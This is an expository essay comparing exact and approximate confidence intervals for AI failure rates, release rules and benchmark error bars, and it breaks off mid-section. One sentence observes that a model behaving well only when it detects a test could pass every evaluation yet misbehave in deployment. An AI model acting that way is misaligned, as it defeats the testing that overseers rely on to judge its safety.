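# Guaranteed Conservative Methods or Calibrated Heuristics for Safety-Critical AI

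## What a guarantee promises and what calibration measures

Before a company releases an AI system, or a regulator allows it into a hospital or onto a road, somebody has to judge how often it will fail. Nobody can observe the true failure rate directly, so testers run a finite number of trials and use some method to turn the data into an output, such as a failure rate, a range for that rate, a set of possible diagnoses, or a safe distance to the car ahead. Some of these methods come with a guarantee, which is a proof that the error stays below a stated limit in every case the assumptions allow. Others have no such proof and are used because they are close to the truth in most of the cases people meet. These are loosely called heuristics. They include approximate formulas, Bayesian estimates (which combine the data with a prior, a starting judgment about which values are plausible), and procedures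 that engineers trust because they have worked well in the past.

Suppose we want to know whether a system fails on fewer than 1% of the requests it receives, and it passes 299 out of 299 independent tests typical of those requests. A system with a 1% failure rate would pass them all only 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power 299 is 0.0495, and a worse system would do so even less often. Certifying only systems that pass every test therefore guarantees that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of being certified. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same figure of 299 prompts for keeping false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%.

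A different answer starts from the other systems the company has tested. Suppose half of them fail 0.1% of the time and half fail just over 1%. The good ones produce a clean record of this length with probability 0.74 and the bad ones with probability 0.05, so about 94% of clean records belong to good systems. If the company's later experience agrees, its 94% is calibrated, meaning that it is right about as often as claimed over many cases.

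If only one system in ten is good, the guarantee still holds, because it never depended on the mix of good and bad systems. But the share of clean records that belong to good systems drops to 62%, so a company still quoting 94% would be badly wrong. A system with a clean record now has a 38% chance of being bad, so a company that took the 5% for that chance would also be badly wrong.

### Coverage

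Most of these methods produce an interval or a set. Coverage is the share of repeated uses in which the interval or set contains the true value, and the nominal level is the coverage a method claims. If testers ran the same trial a thousand times on a system that fails 2% of the time, and 985 of the resulting intervals contained 2%, the coverage at that failure rate would be 98.5%. A method with a nominal level of 95% would be conservative there, meaning its coverage is above the nominal level. If a calibrated 95% method is used once on each of a thousand different systems, about 950 of the intervals contain their own system's failure rate. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines a coverage guarantee for predictions as a requirement that long-run coverage match or exceed the nominal level.

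Coverage usually changes with the true value, which causes much of the disagreement about these methods. For example, a rule for the clean-record test could be to report "at most 1%" after 299 tests without a failure and "at most 100%" otherwise. If a system's true failure rate is 1% or less, both reports are correct, so coverage is 100%. Coverage falls to 95% just above 1%, then rises to 98.9% at 1.5% and 99.8% at 2%. The rule guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its actual coverage is close to 95% only when the true rate is slightly above 1%.

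### The worst case and the average

A method's confidence level can refer to its lowest coverage over all possible true values or to its average coverage. In *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull (1998) point out that statistical theory uses the lowest, and suggest, without survey evidence, that most practitioners probably think of the average. This difference explains much of the misunderstanding about confidence levels. Someone who expects a 95% method to be right 95 times in 100 will find a guaranteed method's intervals needlessly wide, but someone who needs 95% coverage for the particular system being tested can't rely on an average over other systems.

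Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, separates the two ideas by what is repeated. Procedural frequentism is about imagined repetitions of the same experiment with one fixed true value. Empirical frequentism is about a method's actual use on different problems with different true values, and it requires the average reported confidence to match the share of intervals that contain the truth. Berger regards the empirical version as the gold standard. His example is a program that reports 90% confidence on average while only 70% of its intervals contain the true value, which nobody would defend under any philosophy. He notes that errors on the conservative side are often considered acceptable.

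A worst-case guarantee implies a good average, because if coverage is at least 95% at every true value, it is at least 95% averaged over any mixture of them. The converse is false, as *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis* (Bayarri and Berger, 2004) shows with an example. With 50 trials, the coverage of a certain Bayesian-derived 95% interval ranges from 88.4% to 100%, depending on the true rate, and is lowest when that rate is 4.9%. A textbook frequentist would call it an 88.4% interval. But its coverage averaged over a modest range of neighboring true rates stays close to 95% throughout. Since nobody meets a long run of problems that all have a true rate of 4.9%, Bayarri and Berger accept calling it a 95% interval.

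Demortier observes in *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments* that physicists measure the same constant of nature repeatedly and want to know the coverage for that constant, whatever the coverage at nearby values. He suggests replying that calibration constants and sample sizes vary from one measurement to the next, so some averaging takes place anyway. Bayarri and Berger make a similar point about sample sizes, and add that a value of special interest calls for a test of that value instead of an interval. Both replies are weaker for AI releases. A release rule always has a special value, the accepted limit. A fixed protocol may keep the number of trials the same every time, and developers who stop improving a system as soon as it seems good enough will tend to submit systems whose true failure rates are close to the limit. Coverage averaged over all conceivable failure rates is then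 of little use to a regulator.

*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters* proves that the coverage of Bayesian intervals, averaged over the prior, equals their stated probability. If a true value is drawn from the prior and data are then generated from that value, a 95% interval contains 95% of the posterior probability whatever the data turn out to be, so it contains the true value in 95% of all draws. In practice, this depends on the prior resembling the systems that actually turn up. The theorem also allows poor coverage at individual values, but that can be checked. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports 1,000 simulations with different true values, in which a nominal 95% interval missed about 5% of the time. The researchers then picked 20 of the values where it had missed and generated 1,000 new datasets for each. The interval missed between 37 and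 54 times per thousand, or 4.5% overall, so the original misses were due to chance rather than poor coverage at those values. This check covered only 20 values, and a guarantee would have to cover all of them.

Statisticians debated this in the comments printed with Brown, Cai and DasGupta's *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). George Casella objected to intervals that fall short of their stated level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta thought too much coverage was clearly better than too little, and asked who would not prefer a fortune teller whose record exceeds expectations. Brown and colleagues answered that most statistical models are only approximately valid, so the coverage derived from them is approximate too, and "at least 95%" is more precise than the model can support. They conceded that the binomial model, which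 describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials, sometimes holds very precisely. Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) makes the same point in favor of guaranteed intervals, which some regulators require, and calculates how much wider they are or how much more data they need.

Both sides are partly right about AI testing. Counting failures is one of the simplest statistical problems if the tests are independent and resemble real use, but often neither condition holds.

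In practice the two kinds of method mix. Thomas Santner, another of the commentators on Brown and colleagues, took a method that guarantees its stated level and set that level at 93.5% so that average coverage came out near 95%. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, start from heuristic scores that an automated evaluator gives to an AI system's attempts at a task. They rank each new score against a pool of wrong answers that had scored deceptively well, and combine the evidence to limit the chance of releasing an answer on a task the system can't reliably solve. Their proof of this limit relies mainly on the assumption that the pool is at least as deceptive as future failures, which is a judgment about data.

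### Three ways to mislead

A method's intervals can contain the truth less often than their stated coverage, as with Berger's program, whose 90% intervals contain it only 70% of the time. He suggests this could happen in a Bayesian program if users supply priors that are too concentrated, which makes the intervals too short.

A guarantee can also be correct but useless, like an interval from 0% to 100% for a failure rate. Narrower intervals can still be too wide to reveal a real deterioration, for example when the interval is 1% to 6% for an old version of a system and 2% to 9% for its replacement. Strict release rules have the same problem. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models the common policy that a system must pass every test in a suite. As the suite grows, nearly all the systems that pass are good, but the share of good systems that pass shrinks toward zero, and the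 policy becomes "almost perfectly precise and almost useless." In one configuration with strongly correlated tests, it takes 5,182 tests for 99% of the passing systems to be good, and by then the suite rejects more than 90% of good systems.

Finally, the assumptions can be false. Pollanen considers a team with 500 candidate models, 10 of them good, and 12 tests that each miss a bad model 30% of the time. If the correlation between tests is 0.2, as the team assumes, requiring a model to pass all 12 lets through 0.4 bad models on average. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the same rule lets through 4.3, and the share of released models that are good falls from 94% to 62%. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured, but in practice a team is likely to guess the correlation.

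Retesting breaks the clean-record guarantee in a more ordinary way. The 5% applies to one run of 299 tests. Suppose a team whose system fails 1% of the time makes changes that don't help, runs 299 fresh tests, and repeats this until a run comes back clean. By the fourteenth run, the chance that they have had a clean one is more than half. Cho and Sun prove more generally that if each look at the evidence carries some minimum chance of a false pass, and those chances add up without limit, a false pass eventually becomes certain.

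A guarantee rules out only excess misses, and only while its assumptions hold. It doesn't limit how wide an interval may be or how many good systems a rule may reject, and it can't show that its own assumptions are true. Kaur lists three things an evaluation must establish: enough data to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness beyond the particular prompts tested. A sample of 299 prompts meets the first requirement, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass them all, or pass a much larger set, and still misbehave in deployment. Calibration has a related weakness, since a good record on past systems is evidence about the next one only if the next one is similar.

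### False release and false hold

A release decision can be wrong in two ways. A false release deploys a system whose true failure rate is above the accepted limit, and a false hold keeps back a system whose true rate is below it. Any rule can avoid one of these errors entirely by ignoring the other. Cho and Sun note, for example, that a procedure that always abstains makes no false releases because it never releases anything.

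The clean-record rule limits false releases to 5%, but it causes many false holds. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the allowed rate, gets through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time, so the rule holds it back in 78% of cases. Even a system that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate is held back about one time in four. The 95% guarantee is true in all these cases, but it doesn't measure how often the rule holds back systems that meet the requirement.

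Coverage alone does not show the direction of an interval's errors either. Agresti and Coull report that with ten trials, the coverage of the Wilson interval, a widely recommended approximate formula, drops from its nominal 95% to 83.5% when the true failure rate is 1.8%. At that rate, the interval contains the true value whenever the ten trials show no failures, and lies entirely above it whenever they show at least one. Every miss therefore overstates the failure rate. This defect could delay a release needlessly, but it would not lead a developer to release a dangerous system. An interval with 90% coverage whose misses all understated the failure rate would be worse for a release decision, despite its higher coverage.

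Kaur derives the evidence a release needs from the ratio between the harm of deploying an unsafe model and the harm of an unnecessary delay. If releasing a bad system does ten times as much harm as holding back a good one, release is worthwhile when the chance that the system is bad is below one in eleven, about 9%. In the company where half the systems were good, a clean record left a 6% chance that the system was bad, which is low enough to release it. Where only one in ten was good, the same record left a 38% chance, so the company should hold the system back. The 5% guarantee is the same in both companies, but the share of good systems among those they test differs, and no number of trials on a single system can measure that share.

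## Exact and approximate intervals for a failure rate

The simplest way to test an AI system is to run it n times and count the failures, x. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of failing, then x follows the binomial distribution, and the observed rate x/n is the natural estimate of p. Choosing an interval around that estimate is harder. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, found 64 methods in the literature. Most of the argument concerns four of them, and the example of a system that fails once in 20 tests shows how they differ.

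### Four formulas

The Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks, relies on a normal approximation. Over many repetitions of the same n tests, the observed rate scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), known as the standard error. If n is large, the scatter is roughly normal, so the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Since nobody knows p, the Wald method puts the observed rate p̂ = x/n in its place:

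$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With one failure in 20, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/20) = 0.0487, and the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A failure rate can't be negative, so in practice the lower limit is set to 0%. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the same normal approximation but doesn't replace p in the standard error. It keeps every rate p that satisfies

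$$|\hat p-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality, (n + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x²/n ≤ 0. For one failure in 20 this is 23.84p² − 5.84p + 0.05 ≤ 0, which holds between 0.9% and 23.6%. The general solution is

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Since z² is close to 4, the midpoint is almost exactly (x + 2)/(n + 4), the observed rate after adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary passes. This moves the center toward 50%, here from 5% to 12.3%. Agresti and Coull based a classroom rule on this, adding two of each and then applying the Wald formula.

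The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, needs no normal approximation. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a chance of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a chance of only 2.5%:

$$F(x;\,p_U)=0.025, \qquad 1-F(x-1;\,p_L)=0.025$$

Here F(m; p) is the chance of m or fewer failures when the true rate is p. It is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through m failures.

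The lower limit is 0 if there are no failures, and the upper limit is 1 if every test fails. For one failure in 20 tests, the lower limit solves 1 − (1−p)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.13%. The upper limit solves (1−p)²⁰ + 20p(1−p)¹⁹ = 0.025, which gives 24.9%.

The guarantee follows from the definition. The interval lies entirely below the true rate only when the count is so low that the chance of a count that low or lower is under 2.5%, so the chance of this error is also under 2.5%. The same argument applies to intervals entirely above the true rate, so the total chance of missing it is at most 5%, whatever the true rate is. Clopper-Pearson is therefore an exact interval, meaning that it comes from the true sampling distribution and its coverage never falls below the nominal level if the binomial model holds. The coverage of an exact 95% interval can be higher than 95%. *Exact, narrow and fast*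 (2026) describes an interval with the same kind of guarantee for tests that award partial credit, where each result is one of several fixed scores, and shows that it reduces to Clopper-Pearson when the only scores are pass and fail.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior for p has density proportional to p^(−1/2)(1−p)^(−1/2), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than to those in the middle. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data, which is proportional to p^x(1−p)^(n−x), gives a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For one failure in 20, the parameters are 1.5 and 19.5, and Brown and colleagues' table gives limits of 0.5% and 21.1%. When there are no failures, they set the lower limit to zero.

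| Method | One failure in 20 | No failures in 20 | Coverage if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 14.6% | 0% to 0% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0% to 16.1% | 92.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5% to 21.1% | 0% to 11.7% | 98.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0% to 16.8% | 98.4% |

The Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson intervals are more closely related than their derivations suggest. The Clopper-Pearson limits are also quantiles of beta distributions, with parameters x and n − x + 1 for the lower limit and x + 1 and n − x for the upper. Thulin noticed that these are the Bayesian limits from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, calculated after discarding one observation. One failure is discarded for the lower limit, which describes how good the system could be, and one pass for the upper limit, which describes how bad it could be. The Jeffreys method uses x +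 ½ and n − x + ½ for both limits, halfway between the Clopper-Pearson parameters, so its interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson one.

### Why an exact interval covers too often

Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and testers run 20 tests. They will see no failures 35.8% of the time, one failure 37.7%, two 18.9%, three 6.0%, and four or more 1.6%. The coverage at this rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain 5%. If only the intervals for zero to three failures contain 5%, the coverage is 98.4%. If the interval for three failures also excludes 5%, the coverage drops to 92.5%, with no value in between because the number of failures must be whole.

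A method that guarantees at least 95% coverage must therefore have 98.4% coverage here. Wilson's method falls below 95% instead, because its interval for three failures starts at 5.2%. Testers could get exactly 95% at every true rate only by adding a random step to the calculation, and then two teams with identical data could report different intervals.

The coverage follows a saw-tooth pattern as the true rate changes. When the rate rises from 5% to 5.7%, the coverage, which is the chance of seeing three or fewer failures, falls from 98.4% to 97.5%. At that point the exact interval for four failures begins to include the true rate, and the coverage jumps to 99.5%.

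There is a second reason the coverage in this example never gets near 95%, and it matters more for safety testing. Clopper-Pearson allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, but at low failure rates one of the two errors is impossible. With 20 tests, the upper limit is never below 16.8%, its value when there are no failures, so the interval can't lie entirely below a true rate smaller than that. Only the other error remains, so the nominal 95% interval has at least 97.5% coverage. For larger n, the upper limit with no failures is about 3.7/n, so the same thing happens whenever the expected number of failures is below about 3.7.

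### What the averages show

To measure how much this matters, Agresti and Coull calculated coverage exactly, by summing the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate. They did this for true rates from 0 to 1 and averaged the results, treating every rate as equally likely.

| Tests | Mean coverage, exact | Mean coverage, Wilson | Mean coverage, Wald | True rates with coverage of 93% to 97%, exact | True rates with coverage of 93% to 97%, Wilson |
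|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 64.1% | 0% | 46.3% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 87.5% | 39.5% | 88.2% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 90.1% | 61.5% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 83.0% | 96.8% |

With ten tests, the exact interval's coverage is between 93% and 97% for only 7.7% of true failure rates, compared with 60.8% for the Wilson interval. At every sample size Agresti and Coull reported, Wilson's coverage is closer to 95% than the exact interval's for more than 90% of the range of true rates. They concluded that for most applications they would rather have a shorter interval whose coverage is usually close to 95% than one whose coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% but is typically 98% or 99%.

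The averaging is the weak point for safety work. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, only 1% of the weight goes to failure rates below 1%, and a system that fails 60% of the time counts as much as one that fails 0.6% of the time. People testing a nearly finished product don't expect failure rates to be spread this way. Agresti and Coull got similar results with a distribution of true rates centered on 10% with a standard deviation of 5%, but 10% is still a very high failure rate for most safety purposes. Later comparisons also often give little or no weight to very low rates. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) simulated sample sizes from 1 to 100 at true rates from 1% to 99%. The best of its adjusted Wilson intervals reached 95% coverage in about three-quarters of these combinations, but none of them had a true rate below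 1%.

With 100 tests and true failure rates spread evenly between 0% and 1%, the range that matters here, mean coverage is about 99% for Clopper-Pearson, 97% for Jeffreys, 94% for Wilson and 37% for Wald. Wilson is still the closest to the nominal 95%, so Agresti and Coull's main finding still holds. But Wilson's average coverage is now slightly below 95%, and the exact interval is even more conservative than in their table.

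The Wald figure is so low because most of these systems complete most runs of 100 tests without a failure. The Wald interval is then the single point zero, which is wrong for any system that ever fails.

### Which way the misses point

Where the Wilson interval for ten tests has its lowest coverage, every interval that misses the true failure rate lies above it. The same is true with 100 tests, where Agresti and Coull report a minimum coverage of 83.8% at a true rate of .002. After one failure in 100 tests, the interval starts at 0.177%, which they round to .002. If the true rate is just below that, the interval contains it only when there are no failures, which has a probability of 0.99823 to the power 100, or 83.8%.

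The dip remains however many tests are run. As the number of tests n grows, the dip stays near a true rate of 0.1765/n and the coverage at its bottom approaches 83.8%, so the lowest coverage of the Wilson interval never approaches 95%. But the dip is narrow. With 100 tests, coverage is below 90% for true rates between about 0.11% and 0.18%, and again in a very small range just under 0.55%. The dip is also less serious than it sounds, because most of the misses at its bottom occur when there is exactly one failure and the testers report 0.18% to 5.4%, while the true rate is just under 0.18%. Each of these is counted as a complete miss, although no sensible decision would depend on such a small difference.

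Agresti and Coull offer an optional correction that replaces the lower limit after a single failure with −ln(0.95)/n, or about 0.05/n. This raises the minimum coverage for large samples to 89.5%. Brown and colleagues propose a similar change for the first two or three counts.

The coverage of the Jeffreys interval also dips, and this dip is more worrying because the interval errs in the other direction, understating the failure rate. After 50 tests without a failure, its upper limit is just below 4.9%. A system that fails 4.9% of the time passes 50 tests in a row with probability 8.1%, and each time the interval lies entirely below the true rate. Another 3.5% of runs have six or more failures, which puts the interval entirely above the true rate. Together these misses reduce coverage to 88.4%, the figure Bayarri and Berger cite for a Bayesian interval at this rate. The upper limit should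 fall below the true rate 2.5% of the time, but it does so more than three times as often, and it does so after a clean record, when a team is most inclined to release the system. Brown and colleagues suggest using the Clopper-Pearson upper limit whenever there are no failures, which removes the problem. With 20 clean tests, this raises the limit from 11.7% to 16.8%.

Wald intervals also give false reassurance, and far more often. Brown and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The Wald interval's coverage rises steadily with sample size to 94.5% at 591 tests, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the upper limit of the interval for a single failure falls from just above 0.5% to just below it. From then on, the interval is too low whenever there are zero or one failures, which at 592 tests happens about 20% of the time. Nearly all the misses therefore understate the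 failure rate. A team with almost 600 tests might reasonably think its sample was large enough for the textbook formula.

Unusually, Gillibert and colleagues score each method separately on the two kinds of error, and they find the same pattern. Their measure lets the true rate vary somewhat between experiments, which smooths out the saw-tooth. A slightly modified Wilson interval is biased in the opposite direction to the Wald interval. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) plots the coverage of Wilson's upper limit alone for 20 tests. That coverage is mostly above the nominal level at low rates and below it at high ones.

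*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson error bars instead of Wald or Wilson ones because intervals based on the normal distribution contain the true rate too rarely when the count is near zero. This common reason for choosing the exact interval is correct for both alternatives, but it overlooks that Wald intervals miss the true failure rate by being too low and Wilson intervals by being too high.

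### The debate of 2001

Brown and colleagues wrote their 2001 paper mainly to end the use of the Wald interval, and almost no one disagreed with them on that point. They checked the conditions that 11 popular textbooks give for using it, such as at least five expected failures and five expected passes, and found that these don't ensure good coverage. With 40 tests and a true failure rate of 50%, the expected counts are 20 failures and 20 passes, far more than that rule requires, but the coverage is only 91.9%.

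Statisticians disagreed about what should replace the standard Wald interval. Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and Agresti and Coull's adjusted Wald interval for larger ones. They called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice for practice, unless the user insists on at least 95% coverage at every possible failure rate. They added that better exact methods exist even for that purpose.

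Casella, Corcoran and Mehta preferred too much coverage to too little, but argued that the waste was avoidable. They had in mind the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, which keeps the guarantee but drops the requirement that each side's error stay below 2.5%. For every possible true rate, a computer finds a smallest set of counts whose total probability is at least 95%. The interval consists of all the rates whose set includes the observed count.

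Suppose the true failure rate is 4% and there are 20 tests. Zero, one or two failures occur 95.6% of the time, so the Blyth-Still-Casella interval for three failures can exclude 4% and the method still has at least 95% coverage. The Clopper-Pearson interval for three failures has to include 4%, because the probability of three or more failures is 4.4%, which is above the method's 2.5% limit for each side. Its coverage at this rate is therefore 99.3%. Clopper-Pearson reserves its other 2.5% for intervals that lie entirely below the true rate, which can't happen here because even the interval for zero failures includes 4%. Blyth-Still-Casella can use that allowance for intervals that lie above the true rate.

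Corcoran and Mehta compared the lengths of the intervals for 25 tests. The Blyth-Still-Casella interval was longer than the Jeffreys interval at every true rate, but by at most 0.025, which they considered negligible. It was shorter than the Wilson interval for true rates below 10% or above 90%. Casella added that with 100 tests, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval's coverage also varies less than that of Agresti and Coull's interval. He argued that a computer can find the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage by brute force, so there is no reason to accept a formula whose coverage can fall below the stated level.

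In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues disputed that the difference in length was "negligible." They read the same plot as showing that the guaranteed intervals can be 8% longer than Jeffreys and 10% longer than Wilson. They suspected that their critics' preference came from wanting conservative coverage and had little to do with length. They also defended simplicity as a secondary reason for choosing between good methods, after Corcoran and Mehta had said that ease of computation had no role in statistical practice.

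For safety testing, the critics have the stronger argument. The 10% length penalty relative to Wilson arises at middling failure rates. At failure rates below 10%, where safety data usually lie, the guaranteed interval was shorter than Wilson's, so a tester choosing between the two can insist on 95% coverage without accepting a longer interval. The comparison with Jeffreys is less favorable, but Jeffreys is shorter partly because its upper limit is low when no failures have been observed.

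However, Gillibert and colleagues point out that when the two errors are only limited jointly, anyone who relies on the upper limit alone, for example to claim that a treatment's rate of side effects is below it, takes an unknown risk of between 0% and 5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps that risk at or below 2.5%. They also found that for low rates, Blaker's interval, another exact method with unequal sides, has errors close to those of Clopper-Pearson at its upper limit, but errors of up to 5% at its lower limit. Blaker's interval is therefore a tolerable way to shorten the interval if the main concern is missing a danger.

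Brown and colleagues noted that the errors at the two ends of a Wilson interval tend to cancel, so the total is about right even when neither end is. They took no strong position on whether each end should also be accurate separately, though they thought it might depend on whether people would use the limits one at a time. People making a release decision typically use only the upper limit, which they compare with the highest acceptable failure rate.

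### What exactness costs

Thulin found that a Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees coverage, is on average longer than a Jeffreys, Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval by about 1/n, where n is the number of tests. The difference is about one percentage point with 100 tests and a tenth of a point with 1,000. It barely depends on the true failure rate or the confidence level, which surprised Thulin because the lengths themselves depend heavily on both.

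The number of extra tests the exact method needs is similarly stable. For any true rate between 5% and 95%, it needs about 40 more tests than Jeffreys to bring the expected length of the interval down to five percentage points. That is an increase of under 3% at a true rate of 50%, where Jeffreys needs about 1,537 tests, and of 14% at a true rate of 5%, where Jeffreys needs about 292.

Adding a fixed number of tests is therefore the largest proportional increase for safe systems. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% and the testers want an interval one percentage point long. Thulin's formulas give about 764 tests for Jeffreys and 190 more for Clopper-Pearson, an increase of a quarter. The extra tests cost almost nothing if each is an automated prompt, but if each takes a day of an expert's time or a supervised drive, they could determine which method a team can afford.

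Approximate intervals can contain the true rate less often than their nominal level, and Thulin measured their lowest coverage. With 250 tests and true rates between 1% and 99%, the minimum is about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. Even with 2,000 tests, neither Jeffreys nor Wilson has a minimum above 94%. These minimums matter less if the true rate is between 10% and 90%, because coverage is lowest near the ends of the 1% to 99% range.

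Thulin shows that raising an approximate interval's nominal level until its minimum coverage reaches 95% usually makes it require more tests than the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. With 1,000 to 1,500 tests, the Jeffreys interval needs a nominal level of about 96%. At a true rate of 50% and a target length of four percentage points, it then requires 186 more tests than Clopper-Pearson. Adjusting the Clopper-Pearson interval instead works better. In other work on samples of up to 100, Thulin lowered its nominal level until its average coverage was 95%, and the adjusted interval often beat the usual approximate methods.

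Thulin left the Blyth-Still-Casella interval out of the comparison, even though it is the shortest exact interval, because its 90% interval sometimes extends beyond its 95% interval for the same data. A team that reported both would then have to explain why the 90% interval included failure rates that the 95% interval excluded. Other short exact methods can produce two separate intervals with a gap between them. Clopper-Pearson has neither problem, and most statistical software includes it.

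There is also a standard between guaranteeing coverage at every true failure rate and averaging it over all rates. Garthwaite and colleagues require each limit's coverage, averaged between one jump in the saw-tooth pattern and the next, to be at least the nominal level. Since the jumps are close together, a method can't make up for poor coverage at low failure rates with good coverage at high ones. Clopper-Pearson meets this standard, but Wilson doesn't. Garthwaite and colleagues construct the method with the shortest average intervals among those that meet it, and verify its properties by computation for sample sizes up to 200.

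An older method, the mid-P interval, also qualifies at the usual confidence levels. It is calculated like the Clopper-Pearson interval but counts only half the probability of the observed result. For one failure in 20 tests, it gives 0.3% to 22.3%, between the Jeffreys and the exact intervals. After 20 tests without a failure, its upper limit is 13.9%, compared with 16.8% for the exact method. A system with a failure rate just above 13.9% would pass all 20 tests 5% of the time, so the upper limit would fall below the true rate twice as often as the nominal 2.5%. The standard permits this because coverage recovers at slightly higher failure rates.

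Gillibert and colleagues recommend mid-P for general use because the true rate and the sample size vary between experiments, so the saw-tooth pattern in coverage largely averages out. But they think Clopper-Pearson may be better for comparing an observed rate with a fixed theoretical one under controlled conditions. A safety test with a set number of trials and a fixed limit on the failure rate is close to that second case.

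## Error bars on small tests of language models

Researchers usually test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for grading the answers. Many older benchmarks have thousands of questions, but leading models now get most of them right. Tests of advanced abilities are much smaller because each item is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives several examples. One legal benchmark has 510 contracts, which law students and attorneys labeled at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath, written with more than 60 mathematicians, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. A test of machine-learning engineering has 75 tasks, and a well-known mathematics competition has only 15 questions.

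Testers often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model. They should do this on separate items from the ones they use for the final score, which makes the final sample even smaller. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. A benchmark of 100 items would then leave 20 to 30 for the reported result.

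People mostly use error bars on these scores to decide whether one model is better than another. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* describes how labs often draw bars one standard error long in each direction, and readers mistakenly take a gap between two bars as proof that one model is better. If two models are equally good and the tests are large and independent, their bars will fail to overlap about 16% of the time. With 95% intervals, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

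### Simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals on simulated data, since nobody knows a real model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 data sets of independent answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

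With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull calculated for the same range of true rates. The bootstrap also fell short of 95%. It resamples the observed answers with replacement thousands of times and takes its interval from the spread of the results.

The Wald and bootstrap intervals both shrink to a point when a model answers every question correctly. The bootstrap interval does so because every resample of a perfect score is also perfect. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals in real results from the 15-question mathematics competition. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 15 out of 15 about 46% of the time. After such a score, the Wilson interval runs from 79.6% to 100%, the exact interval from 78.2% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all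 accuracies as equally likely, from 79.4% to 99.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They reject the exact interval as too wide in practice, citing Agresti and Coull among others. This is reasonable for their purpose of comparing models across the whole range of accuracies. Their simulations are weaker evidence about which interval to use in safety testing, because very few of the simulated systems had low failure rates. Agresti and Coull's averages have the same limitation.

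The Bayesian interval was also guaranteed to succeed in the main simulation, because the true accuracies were drawn from its own prior. The more informative experiments drew the accuracies from other distributions, centered on 17%, 50% and 83%. In those experiments, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests but improved quickly as the tests grew. Further runs fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. None of these experiments concentrated on failure rates below 5%.

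Still, the uniform prior can be almost as conservative as the Clopper-Pearson method. By the relationship Thulin noticed, its upper limit on the failure rate is exactly the Clopper-Pearson limit for the same number of failures and one extra pass. After 100 tests without a failure, the two limits are 3.59% and 3.62%. A system with a failure rate just above the uniform prior's limit would pass all 100 tests 2.6% of the time, close to the nominal 2.5%. For a system just above the Jeffreys limit, that probability is more than three times the nominal 2.5%. A team that wants a Bayesian interval for a release decision has good reason to choose the uniform prior.

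### Several questions on one passage

Reading tests often ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get more than one of them wrong, so the answers aren't independent. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for answers that tend to be right or wrong together:

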